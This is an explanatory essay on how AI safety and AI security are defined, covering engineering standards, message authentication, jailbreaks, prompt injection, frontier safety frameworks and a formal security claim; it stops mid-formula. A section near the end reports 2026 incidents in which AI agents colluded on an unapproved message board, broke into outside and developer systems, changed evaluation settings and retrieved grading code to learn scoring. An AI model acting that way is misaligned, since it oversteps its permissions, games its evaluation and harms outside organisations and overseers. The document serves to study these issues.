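# Secure Artificial Intelligence as a Developer's Goal: What Would Count as a Secure AI System

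## What safety and security mean in engineering

A secure system protects what its owner values against people who deliberately try to misuse, alter, steal or disable it. Engineers have long asked this of locks, banks and telephone networks, and now ask it of artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, programs that write and run code, and assistants that read a company's email and act on it. Many developers of such systems name security among their goals. Whether a developer has reached that goal depends on what "security" means, and the usual way to define it is to compare it with safety, a related term with its own history and standards.

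Several languages have one word for both safety and security. Chinese engineers write *anquan*, and the French title of the international guide on safety uses *sécurité*. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, argues that the shared word leads reviewers to overlook risks, and gives the example of a self-driving car whose maker claims a safeguard for every hazard it has identified. If an attacker gets past the signature check on software updates, they can install code that changes what the car's sensors treat as an obstacle, and the maker's claim no longer holds. Reviewers who think of safety and security together as *anquan* may keep asking whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask who can sign an update. English-speaking engineers have separate standards for safety and security. The safety standards, such as IEC 61508 for industrial electronics and ISO 26262 for cars,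 start from hazards and failures, while the security standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for organisations and ISO/SAE 21434 for cars, start from assets and threats.

### Safety as tolerable risk

The reference definition of safety comes from Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who draft standards. The current text, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The probability of harm depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and how likely they are to avoid or limit the harm.

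A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. The tolerable level can therefore change, and ISO/IEC want drafters to review it when new technology makes a further reduction affordable. A safe product still carries some risk. The guide advises against phrases like "safety helmet", because buyers may take them to mean that there is no risk, and recommends "protective helmet" instead. Menon and Vidalis, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, describe the British rule as reducing a safety risk until it is "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, say that reduction can stop when the cost of another measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

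Guide 51 requires drafters to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children and people with disabilities. It also ranks the remedies. Designers should first remove the hazard from the design, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for the user. The guide's reason is that guards can fail or be bypassed, and users might not follow instructions. A list of forbidden uses that ships with a product is information for the user, so under the guide it cannot replace a design measure or a guard.

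Nancy Leveson, an engineer who brought the methods of system safety to software, argued that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, not of any single component. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) illustrates this with air traffic control. The accident to prevent is a mid-air collision, but that depends partly on how alert the pilots are, which the control system cannot affect. Its engineers therefore try to prevent a hazard, which is a condition that can lead to the accident and that the system can control. Here, the hazard is two aircraft coming closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Safety defined this way differs from reliability. Rushby describes a reactor protection program that begins by marking every reading as dangerous and clears each one only after checking it. If the program stalls halfway, it may shut the reactor down for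 no reason, which makes it unreliable but still safe.

A system can also cause harm when nothing in it has failed. Gleirscher and Kugele mention a mobile robot whose parts all work but which may still kill someone because it was not given the ability to stop early for moving obstacles. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) contrasts safety in this respect with reliability and performance, which an engineer can reason about one component at a time. There is some evidence that serious faults do arise between components. Rushby reports that of 197 potentially significant or catastrophic faults found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, three were coding errors and 194 were problems in the specifications of functions and interfaces. Two spacecraft are a small sample, but the proportion suggests that testing components in isolation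 provides weak evidence of safety.

### Security and the adversary

Mühlberg (2022), in *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT*, distinguishes security from safety by the presence of an intelligent and malicious adversary who can act outside the limits the designers had in mind. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, break a security problem into an asset, which is something of value; an adversary who wants to steal, spoil or misuse it; and a vulnerability, which is a weakness the adversary can exploit. A threat model is a description of who the adversary is, what they know, what they can do and what they want. A bicycle lock that stops a passer-by with bare hands may be useless against a thief with an angle grinder, so a buyer learns very little from hearing that the lock is "secure" unless they also know what kind of thief it can stop.

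Defenders usually want to preserve three properties. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody alters anything without permission, and availability means that the system keeps working for those entitled to use it. In the early 1990s, Rushby found that security researchers had worked mainly on confidentiality, less on integrity, and least on attacks that deny people a service.

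An adversary also changes how engineers can use probabilities. Safety engineers can often estimate how frequently a part will fail, because accidents, unlike attacks, are not aimed at the weakest part. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a failure that would occur by accident once in a million runs may happen every time once an attacker controls the path to it. Security engineers therefore tend to reason about the worst case. Small probabilities can mislead even without an attacker. Rushby describes a weapon whose release required many independent cryptographic codes, which led to an estimate of less than 2<sup>-429</sup> for the chance of an accidental release. But the program compared the codes in such a way that one processor bit stuck at zero would have made every comparison succeed.

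### A checksum and a keyed code

A single message illustrates the difference. Lin and colleagues use the stock characters of cryptography. Alice sends a message to Bob, and Eve has access to the line between them. Suppose the message is "pay 250 to account 4417".

The line is noisy, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message. A toy version adds up the digits and keeps the last digit of the total. Here 2+5+0+4+4+1+7 makes 23, so she sends a 3 along with the message. If noise turns 250 into 260, Bob gets a total of 24. His check digit is 4 instead of 3, so he asks Alice to send the message again. This version misses errors that cancel out, such as 340 for 250. Real networks use a stronger method, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed, public divisor, and sends the remainder. With a 32-bit remainder,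 randomly garbled data passes about one time in four billion.

Eve alters the message deliberately, so she can update the checksum to match. She changes 250 to 950, adds up the digits to get 30, and replaces the check digit 3 with a 0. Bob's check succeeds. A better checksum would not stop her, because the method is public and needs no secret. With a CRC, for example, Alice sends the message *m* with CRC(*m*), and Eve substitutes *m′* with CRC(*m′*). Bob recomputes CRC(*m′*), and it matches the value he received.

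To stop Eve, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a secret key *k*, and Alice sends *m* with a message authentication code, MAC(*m*, *k*), a tag that depends on both the message and the key. Bob uses *k* to recompute the tag and check that it matches. Eve may know the algorithm and may have seen many genuine messages, but to pass off *m′* she needs MAC(*m′*, *k*), and if the code is well designed, she can do no better than guess. With a 128-bit tag, one guess succeeds with probability 2<sup>-128</sup>, or about one in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The keyed code also detects errors caused by noise, but it requires Alice and Bob to share a key in advance and keep it secret.

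The tag gives real but limited protection. It does not provide confidentiality, so Eve can still read the message unless Alice encrypts it. Eve can also cut the line, which ends availability. She can record today's message and send it again tomorrow with its valid tag, so that Bob pays twice, unless Alice numbers her messages and Bob refuses repeats. If Alice types 2500 by mistake, the tag will still be valid and Bob will pay the wrong amount.

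### Security as the enforcement of a policy

Computer scientists have a more general definition that covers all of these cases. Matt Bishop's textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science* defines a security policy as a division of a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) restates the idea, defining a breach as any entry into an unauthorised state and a security mechanism as whatever enforces the policy. For Alice and Bob, the policy might be that Bob acts only on messages that Alice wrote, so the state in which he pays out 950 is unauthorised. The keyed code blocks a route to that state that the checksum leaves open to Eve.

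The Bell–La Padula model, a classic policy from the 1970s, applies such a rule to a whole computer. Every program and file has a classification. A program may read only files at or below its own level, and may write only to files at or above it. The restriction on writing stops a program with access to top-secret files from copying them into an unclassified one. But a policy covers only what its designers thought to include. Rushby explains that a program can obey both rules and still leak information through a covert channel. For example, it might fill and empty a shared disk in a pattern that a program with lower clearance can observe.

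Under this definition, a system either is or isn't secure, at least once its policy is stated precisely enough to test. A system can meet the definition even if its policy is bad. Singhal contrasts this with safety, since society decides which risks are tolerable, while a system's owner writes its security policy. His example is a gun locked in a safe that only its owner can open. The gun is secure because nobody unauthorised can use it, but the owner could still shoot someone. Singhal offers this as an analytical contrast, not a division between professions, and engineers can write a security policy that covers a whole system and the people in it.

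In a 1992 article, *On the Meaning of Safety and Security*, Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson distinguished safety from security by the kind of harm a system can do. In the wording that Gleirscher and Kugele quote, a service is safety-critical if its behaviour could be enough to cause "absolute harm", and security-critical if it could cause "relative harm" but never absolute harm. In other words, a safety-critical system can hurt us directly, while the failure of a security-critical system helps other people to hurt us. For example, a failed brake can injure a driver without anyone intending harm, while a leaked list of a bank's customers harms them only if someone such as a fraudster uses it.

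Engineers who use this distinction can classify an event differently from those who sort by intent. If a criminal disables a car's brakes over the internet, an engineer who sorts by intent will call it a security failure, while one who follows Burns, McDermid and Dobson will call the brakes safety-critical however they failed. Researchers who apply the two words to AI have inherited the disagreement. A developer does best to consider separately who might cause a failure and what the failure would do.

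### Safe but insecure, secure but unsafe

A system can be safe but not secure, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is safe under normal conditions but open to remote hacking. It may brake for every pedestrian until an attacker takes control of it. Their opposite example is a medical AI system that resists every attempt to steal its data but is unsafe because of biases built into it. It could give worse advice to some groups of patients for years without any intrusion, and better encryption would not help those patients.

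Safety and security sometimes conflict. When the power fails, a fail-safe electric lock opens so that people can get out, while a fail-secure one stays locked to keep thieves out. *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* (2014) resolves this conflict for a building by making the office doors fail-safe and the doors of the document safes fail-secure. This works because the people and the papers are behind different doors, but a designer who has to protect both with one door must choose which to put first.

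More often, safety and security depend on each other. Menon and Vidalis note that a break-in can disable the backup system that a safety case relies on. Safety features can also give an attacker a way in, and Zhao lists remote diagnostic ports, emergency maintenance passwords and software update channels as examples.

### The parts of an AI system

All of this vocabulary applies to AI systems, which have some unusual assets. Developers make a model by running a learning procedure over training data, often a vast collection of text, images or code. This produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and change it. A user steers the model with a prompt, which is text or other input, and the developer or a business customer often adds standing instructions. Many systems also connect the model to tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a program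 that executes code, so a bad output can lead to a harmful action. Guardrails are restrictions meant to stop certain outputs or actions. Some are behaviors that the developer trains into the weights, and others are separate filters that check inputs and outputs.

An adversary can attack each part. Qi and colleagues describe attackers who plant false examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, and others who extract sensitive training data from a model. A thief may copy the weights. A user may find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its guardrails forbid. In a prompt injection, somebody attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page or an email, which the model reads and follows against the user's wishes.

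How much a developer can do about any of this depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on machines the developer controls, and users send it prompts over the internet. The developer can watch for abuse, repair a filter quickly, close an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor their use or recall them. Users gain privacy and can adapt the model to their own work. They also gain control over the guardrails, because they can switch off a filter that ships with the weights but not one that runs on the developer's server.

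## How AI safety and AI security have been defined, and where the definitions conflict

Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot and gets it to explain how to build a bomb. Some researchers would call this a safety failure because the answer could help someone hurt people, while others would call it a security failure because the user deliberately got past a guardrail. The choice of word can affect the law. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" rules and assume the rules will cover attacks. Policymakers who think of safety as preventing accidents may then write rules that leave attacks out.

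Researchers have distinguished AI safety from AI security in three main ways: by whether someone intended the harm, by whether the system or the world around it needs protection, and by who decides how much risk is acceptable. Four cases help test these distinctions. The first is a jailbreak. The second is a medical model that gives worse advice to some groups of patients. In the third, a careless user asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take and follows a wrong answer without checking it. In the fourth, an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) breaks into another organisation's computers although no person wanted it to, which happened several times in 2026.

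### Accident or attack

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by whether the harm is intentional. They define AI safety as a system's ability to "avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions" when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. AI security is its ability to "remain resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". A chatbot has a safety problem if it gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, and a security problem if an attacker uses prompt injection to get past its filters and make it write malicious code.

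Their main reason is that accidents and attacks require different tools. To prevent accidents, developers train a model toward human preferences, test it under conditions that differ from its training data, and give operators a way to shut it down. To resist attacks, they control access, check the training data for poisoned examples, and protect the weights from theft. A funder or regulator who treats safety and security as the same thing may pay for one set of tools and expect the results of the other. American funders have sometimes separated the two. Qi and colleagues note that a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded such work through its own programme.

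Lin and colleagues trace the confusion to the history of the field. From the mid-2000s, people who wrote about AI safety mostly wanted to protect humanity from a future machine with general intelligence, whether the danger came from a flaw or an unforeseen interaction. They paid little attention to human attackers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and others published in 2016, was about accidents and treated security as a separate but related field. As models spread and misuse became a practical worry, some researchers widened "safety" to include misuse.

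Intent is often hard to establish. Qi and colleagues give the example of people who type provocative messages into a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun, as users did with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. Tay produced offensive posts as a result, but it is hard to say whether those users were attackers. It is also unclear whose intention the word "unintended" refers to. In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden answer and the developer does not, and Lin and colleagues go by the user's intention. Their examples of adversaries are hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored groups and malicious insiders, all of them people. If a model attacks on its own, there is no adversary under their definition of security.

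### Which way the harm travels

Qi and colleagues describe four ways in which safety and security have differed. First, safety usually protects the outside world from the system, while security protects the system from "malicious external actors". Second, the threat model includes an adversary in security but usually doesn't in safety. Third, the fields frame the problem differently, since security engineers plan for the worst case and safety engineers for the likely ones. Fourth, governance and liability differ because separate officials, experts and laws often deal with each field.

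In aviation, for example, safety officials enforce standards for aircraft and flight procedures, while security officials screen passengers and require stronger cockpit doors. A process that works well for one may do little for the other. The US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage safety risks, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they also considered cybersecurity, which Congress made a legal requirement in 2022. Qi and colleagues suspect a similar gap among AI developers. In Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models, they counted 299 uses of the word "safety" and five of "security", none of them in a discussion of attacks on AI. A word count is weak evidence, since a report can discuss attacks under other names, but the medical device rules suggest the worry is reasonable.

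Distinguishing safety from security by the direction of protection helps clarify an argument over whether jailbreaks matter. Critics of jailbreak research object that a jailbroken chatbot's bomb instructions are too naive and impractical to put anyone in much danger. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, and that breaking it is a security failure even if no harm follows. They want researchers to study such failures early because the possible harm will grow as models become more capable. If the attack starts a chain of events that ends with someone getting hurt, that is a separate failure, one of safety.

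A guardrail can therefore be good for safety but bad for security. One that attackers easily get past may still keep most ordinary users from seeing harmful answers, so Qi and colleagues want evaluators to judge guardrails separately with and without an adversary. In 2019, image recognition researchers similarly found that a defence attackers had already beaten still made classifiers more reliable on pictures with ordinary distortions.

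Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, had already distinguished safety from security by the direction of harm. In her account, safety aims to "prevent a system from impacting its environment in an undesirable or harmful way". Security aims to prevent agents or conditions in the environment, which are often but not always adversarial, from affecting the system in such a way. Her definition of security therefore allows for threats without malice, which matter for AI agents.

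Khlaaf objected mainly to another use of "safety", common among AI developers, who may call a system safe if it does what they intended or acts in line with human values. She argues that this confuses safety with a system requirement, which is a statement of what the system is for. One requirement for a self-driving car might be to get into the right lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, moving at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car can do exactly what its well-meaning maker intended and still cause a crash, so someone has to work out what harm a system could do even if it works exactly as intended.

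Sorting by direction is difficult too, because it requires deciding where the system ends. Take an email assistant that reads a message with hidden instructions and forwards the user's mail to a stranger. If the mailbox is part of the system, an attacker has breached the system's confidentiality. If the system is only the model, the attacker manipulated the model and the model harmed the user, so the case involves both security and safety. Common tests also change category with the definition. Lin and colleagues count red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as a security tool. Khlaaf regards much of it as safety work, since the testers look for harm the model could do rather than check how well anyone can detect and respond to an attack.

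### Who decides what is acceptable

Singhal adds two more contrasts to the one between risks that society tolerates and a policy that an owner writes. Safety covers the whole system, including the people who use it and their foreseeable misuse, while engineers enforce a security policy at a boundary, often around a single component. Safety work can stop once the remaining risk is tolerable, at least until conditions change, but security work against an adversary who keeps adapting has no natural stopping point, so the owner has to choose one.

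Singhal applies these contrasts to frontier safety frameworks, in which leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, each set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit to safeguards once a model crosses one. Meta promises to go ahead only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and it decides which levels are acceptable. The frameworks mainly cover the model and the barriers around it. The companies consider whether the model might undermine its safeguards, deceive its developer or interfere with its operators, and they judge a safeguard by whether the model stays inside the boundary. Even where a framework covers biological, chemical or cyber harm, the company measures what the model can do and how tightly its safeguards contain it. Singhal concludes that the frameworks provide security, which the companies call safety.

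Singhal accepts that a security measure, such as keeping a model away from dangerous tools, can lower real risks and make people safer. But the measure can't show that the remaining risk is tolerable. Singhal calls the belief that it can the "conscience fallacy", in which people think a system is safe because its makers have installed a conscience in its most visible part. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has only the text in front of it, so it cannot check what the business running it intends, what the user has left unsaid, or what other software will do with its answer. Because every copy shares the same training, a mistake in the guidelines for ranking its answers can reach every place where the model runs.

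Singhal also borrows from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers, who wrote in 1952 that security can mean the absence of threats or the absence of fear, and that people can have one without the other. A company that publishes a framework and keeps to it may calm the public without showing that the danger is small.

Singhal argues that the developer still picks the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough, and so settles a question that belongs to society. His claim concerns definitions, and he leaves open how well the frameworks work. He grants that a model's capabilities seem a reasonable place to start, since the frameworks also assess the risks of deployment and the harm that remains after safeguards, and assign responsibility within the company. Practice is also moving beyond the model. In November 2026 OpenAI described safeguards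 at every stage from training to deployment, and independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

This answer is convincing about who decides, but it doesn't quite show that the frameworks are about security. A carmaker also makes the first judgement of whether its brakes are safe enough. If it judged them too leniently, most engineers would call that bad safety work rather than security. It would also be odd if the same test of the same model changed from security to safety when a regulator took over the threshold. Singhal's point about scope is harder to answer. A company can meet every threshold in its framework while a hospital connects the model to the wrong records or patients trust it too much, and tests of the model alone would reveal neither problem.

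### Broader uses of both words

Many influential documents follow none of these definitions closely. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and others wrote with British government support in January 2025, uses "safety" very broadly. As Lin and colleagues quote it, safety includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", so using a chatbot for fraud is a safety matter even if the chatbot works as designed. The report defines security more narrowly, as being "resilient to technical interference" such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code.

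Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA also treat security as part of safety. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) define safety as preventing or reducing unacceptable outcomes for people, organisations or society, "whether accidental or adversarial", and security as protecting the system and its assets against adversaries. They argue that a security failure in an agent easily leads to harm. An agent might read hidden text on a web page and transfer its user's money. A few pages later, they say they will use the two words interchangeably, since users can come to harm either way. Both the security part and the safety part of their published test data consist mostly of attacks, which someone who distinguishes safety from security by intent would not expect of the safety part.

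In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent causes trouble without any attacker. It begins contacting suppliers, negotiates aggressively, and impersonates a human without permission. They trace this behaviour to a misaligned goal, but call the impersonation a security risk because it is a failure of authorisation.

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) use "security" as the broader word. They shorten the framework's name to "AI Security Framework", although it includes 25 categories of harmful content as well as attacks. They define AI safety as helping to make AI systems ethical, reliable, fair and transparent, and keeping them in line with human values. This definition mentions neither harm nor tolerable risk, so Khlaaf's complaint applies to it. Unlike most others, their definition of security includes "ensuring AI accountability".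 People now lend agents their own permissions and accounts, and Chang and colleagues want the agents' actions to be transparent, auditable and controllable, which would be useful even when nobody is attacking.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) explain the widening of "safety" with an idea from psychology. Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 to describe how words about harm gradually come to cover more. For example, researchers in the 1970s used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The word then spread to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or threatening someone online, and to milder behaviour, such as a single or unintended act.

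Fearnley and Habli use the engineering sense of safety as their baseline. In AI, the word has come to cover other kinds of harm, including systemic injustice, such as biased hiring and damage to democracy, and the possible extinction of humanity. It has also come to cover harms less severe than injury and trauma, such as anxiety, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot. They attribute much of this broadening to the technology, because AI systems reach more people and influence them in more personal ways than older industrial systems did.

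They see both benefits and drawbacks in the widening, and don't judge whether it is good overall. One benefit is that if "safety" could mean many things, people who write safety cases have to specify which harms they have considered. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The drawbacks include disputes over what the field is for. After the AI Safety Summit of 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that governments had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US agency for workplace safety responsible for workplace discrimination too. Developers can also use the vague word to present a general improvement in a model's abilities as an advance in safety, which critics call "safetywashing".

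Fearnley and Habli rely on selected quotations and did not count how writers have used the word over time, so their evidence that it is used broadly is better than their evidence that its meaning has drifted. The history given by Lin and colleagues also complicates the claim about extinction, because people who worked on AI safety in the 2000s were already worried about catastrophe. That meaning may have come from a separate tradition rather than from a gradual broadening of the engineers' term.

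### How the government institutes dropped "safety"

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Fearnley and Habli quote the institute's early account of "safety-relevant properties", which included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and, as Singhal notes, refocused it on national security and crime. Its priorities now include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these involve someone who intends harm, so the new name fits the definition of security based on intent. Under the definition based on the direction of harm, most of them would still be safety problems, because the victims are people outside the AI system.

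The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. Officials had planned in late May to keep the word, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), but days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a shift in focus toward the potential of commercial AI, although the centre would continue to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

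*Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a White House campaign, begun in September 2026, to rename AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. By 12 October, Reuters was using the institute's current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The name contains neither "safety" nor "security", but the stated mission has hardly changed. In 2025 NIST gave it as "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems", and the centre's current page has the same phrase with "SI" in place of "AI".

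### AI agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI was running. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

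Some agents also got into OpenAI's own computers. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents used other agents' work to run commands on its research machines, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot".

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents only partly to the misconfiguration. It also judged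 the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

People at both companies set up tests of hacking ability and meant the hacking to stay inside the tests. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at either company wanted to attack an outside organisation. At Anthropic, a human error put real systems within reach. At OpenAI, the isolation failed, and hundreds of agents combined in a way the testers had apparently not planned for.

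Singhal does not discuss these incidents, but he objects to the usual description of such events, that the model "went rogue", because a model's judgement comes from the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers and drafted its guiding principles, and other people set the limits that it crosses. Behaviour that one policy permits can count as rogue under another. He wants incident reports to cover who decided what, as well as what the model did. That is good advice for Anthropic's four cases, where someone misconfigured a network. Such a report would explain less about the agents at OpenAI, because the decision about how to isolate them does not account for what 700 of them went on to do.

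### The four cases under each definition

| Case | By intent (Lin and colleagues) | By direction of protection (Qi and colleagues) | By who sets the standard (Singhal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot | Security: the user attacks it on purpose | Security when the guardrail breaks; also safety if the answer hurts someone | Security, if the developer's policy forbids the answer |
| A medical model gives some groups worse advice | Safety: nobody intends the harm | Safety: the harm falls on patients | Safety, if society would not tolerate the risk |
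| A careless user follows a wrong answer | Safety: the user is not hostile | Safety: the harm falls on the user | Safety: the misuse is foreseeable, even if the model breaks no rule |
| An agent breaks into an outside system with no human attacker | Safety for the agent's developer; unclear for the system's owner | Safety for the agent's developer, security for the system's owner | Security, if a policy forbids it; also safety, if society would not tolerate the risk |

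The definition by intent classifies the biased medical model by a cause that patients can't see. Lin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who poisons training data to skew a model's diagnoses. Under this definition, the resulting bad advice would be a security failure, even if the same advice would be a safety failure when the bias was accidental. Under the definition by direction, the poisoning is a security failure and the harm to patients is still a safety failure, which seems closer to how a hospital would have to deal with it.

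There is less disagreement about careless users. Qi and colleagues list overreliance among the problems of safe operation, and Ghosh and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to "Plan my day efficiently" and finds that it has cancelled a doctor's appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and it did roughly what the user told it to. A security policy would probably not have prevented this, because a calendar assistant has permission to cancel appointments.

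Under the definition by policy, a developer could make the jailbreak stop counting as a breach by deleting the rule against giving bomb instructions. The system would then be secure because its owner no longer forbade anything it did. But the chatbot would give the same instructions to anyone who asked, and the public would be no safer. When a developer claims that a model is secure, a buyer therefore needs to read the policy as well as the test results.

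The break-ins are the hardest case for the definition by intent. It covers the developers' side, since Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives among the causes of safety failures. It is much less useful for Hugging Face, which had to respond to the intruder as it would to any other. Lin and colleagues define the security of AI systems against human adversaries, but here the intruder was an AI system. The remedies don't fit the safety category either, because isolation and access control would have helped most, and Lin and colleagues class access control under security. Counting AI agents as possible adversaries could repair the definition, but developers would then have to defend their own computers against their own models.

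Sorting by the direction of harm works better because it fits both organisations' positions. OpenAI's agents harmed the outside world, and Hugging Face was harmed from outside. Qi and colleagues specify "malicious" actors, though, and it is doubtful whether an agent trying to find out its score is malicious. Khlaaf's wording avoids that problem. Neither definition settles how to classify what happened on OpenAI's own research machines. If the system is a single agent, those machines are outside it, and the damage the agent did to them is a safety failure. If the system is the whole test setup, one part of it attacked another, as a dishonest employee might, and a security team would want to investigate.

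Under the definition by policy, any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach, even without malice or an adversary. Hugging Face had not authorised the agents to enter, so by its policy the break-in was a breach. Whether it also breached the developers' policy depends on what they had written down. Developers who assume that a model cannot reach the internet may write a policy that doesn't mention outside computers, and the model can then break into one without entering any state they had ruled out. Singhal warns that no policy written in advance can anticipate every situation, but this gap would have been easy to close. If a developer's policy puts every machine outside the test off limits, a break-in is a breach even when the model's instructions describe everything around it as a simulation.

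## Stating a security claim that can be tested

To test a claim that an email assistant is secure, a tester needs to know what counts as a breach, who is trying to cause one, and how to measure whether they succeed. The word "secure" alone specifies none of these. A more complete claim would be that outsiders who can email the user, but cannot log in to the account, get the assistant to forward mail to an unapproved address in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts. The policy is that mail goes only to approved addresses, and these outsiders are the threat model. The measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, under a stated threat model, that make the system break its policy. If a tester succeeds 50 times in 10,000 attempts, the claim is almost certainly false.

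The claim also depends on how people use the system. Khlaaf proposes that AI developers borrow the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, a description of the specific conditions in which a system is meant to work properly. Most audits of algorithms examine general properties without one. She argues that without such a description, the risk of a general-purpose model is impossible to evaluate because the model has too many possible applications. For the email assistant, the description would cover the model version, the tools the assistant can use and the kinds of mailbox it can open. The tools matter because testing an assistant that can only read mail doesn't show whether one that can also send mail is secure.

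### The formal statement

Bishop's division of a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones leads to a formal version of such claims. Let *A* be the set of authorised states and *s*<sub>0</sub> the state in which the system starts. Let *C* be a class of attackers, described by the actions open to them. Reach<sub>*C*</sub>(*s*<sub>0</sub>) is then the set of all states the system can get into while an attacker from *C* takes any of those actions in any order. The system is secure against *C* if

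Reach<sub>*C*</sub>(*s*<sub>0</sub>) ⊆ *A*

In words, every state reachable by an attacker of class *C* lies in the authorised set.

For the email assistant, a state includes the contents of the mailbox, the list of approved addresses and a record of the messages sent. A state is unauthorised if the record contains a message sent to an address not on the list. The attacker can only send the user an email, but the email can contain any text. Proving the claim requires showing that no possible text leads to an unauthorised state, so a single text that does is enough to refute it.

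Widening the class of attackers can only add reachable states. A system that is secure against skilled attackers is therefore also secure against anyone who can do only some of what they can, but a claim about outsiders does not cover an employee who can edit the list of approved addresses. Deleting a rule, such as the one against bomb instructions, enlarges *A* and so makes the claim easier to meet.

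Some systems that most engineers would call secure fail this strict test. Eve might guess the right tag for a forged message, so the system can reach a state in which Bob accepts a forgery, though this is very unlikely. Cryptographers therefore use a weaker version, in which the probability that an attacker from *C* gets outside *A* within *n* attempts is at most a small number ε. For one guess at a 128-bit tag, ε is 2<sup>-128</sup>. This weaker version also suits AI models, whose outputs often vary at random. A developer who states ε has to state *n* as well.

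### Average loss and worst loss

Developers usually judge a learned model by its loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. Write *L*(θ, *x*) for the loss of a model with weights θ on an input *x*. In ordinary training, developers adjust the weights to reduce the average loss over inputs drawn from some distribution *D*:

average loss = E<sub>*x*~*D*</sub> [*L*(θ, *x*)]

An attacker doesn't draw inputs from *D*. If *X*<sub>*C*</sub> is the set of inputs that attackers of class *C* may choose, the relevant quantity is

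worst loss = max<sub>*x* ∈ *X*<sub>*C*</sub></sub> *L*(θ, *x*)

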